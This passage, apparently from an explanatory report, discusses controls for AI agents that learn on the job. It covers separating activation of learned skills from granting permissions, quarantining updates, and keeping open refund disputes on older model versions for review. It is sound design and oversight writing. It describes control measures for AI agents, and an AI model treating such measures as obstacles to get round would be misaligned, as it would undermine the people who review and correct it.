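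For agents that learn while they work, Shajari describes two separate decisions: whether what the agent has learned is good enough to activate, and what the agent may then do. A new skill doesn't give the agent new authority. Until the second decision, the new version can stay in quarantine or work only where it can't cause outside effects. A company could also limit the agent to making suggestions until new test results are in, or let it keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies. The prototype tests didn't include a learning agent, so it isn't known whether these rules would interrupt its work so often that the learning would no longer be worthwhile.

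The decision about who gets an update could also depend on the work in progress. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that take on long-running digital jobs. Some of these jobs end when the agent delivers a result, but others stay open for weeks, through approvals and later events, and the agent must track which parts are unfinished. Xu and colleagues argue that agents should improve from experience "without disrupting ongoing responsibilities", and treat doing the work and improving the agent as two loops that affect each other.

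For the mail company, this would mean limiting an update according to which cases depend on it. A refund dispute that began with E and K would stay with them until it closed, and new disputes would start with E′ and K′. An update would then not change the company's position halfway through a customer's case. Reviewers would also have a list of open cases to check, which is more manageable than checking every message the model might receive.

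With this approach, a single year-long dispute would keep two old models running for the whole year. It also doesn't work for everything, since F makes one forecast for the whole company and can't use the old counts for some customers and the new ones for others. Xu and colleagues present the interaction between the two loops as a direction for research, so for now it is reasonable to try this on long, high-stakes cases, such as refund disputes, before relying on it more widely.
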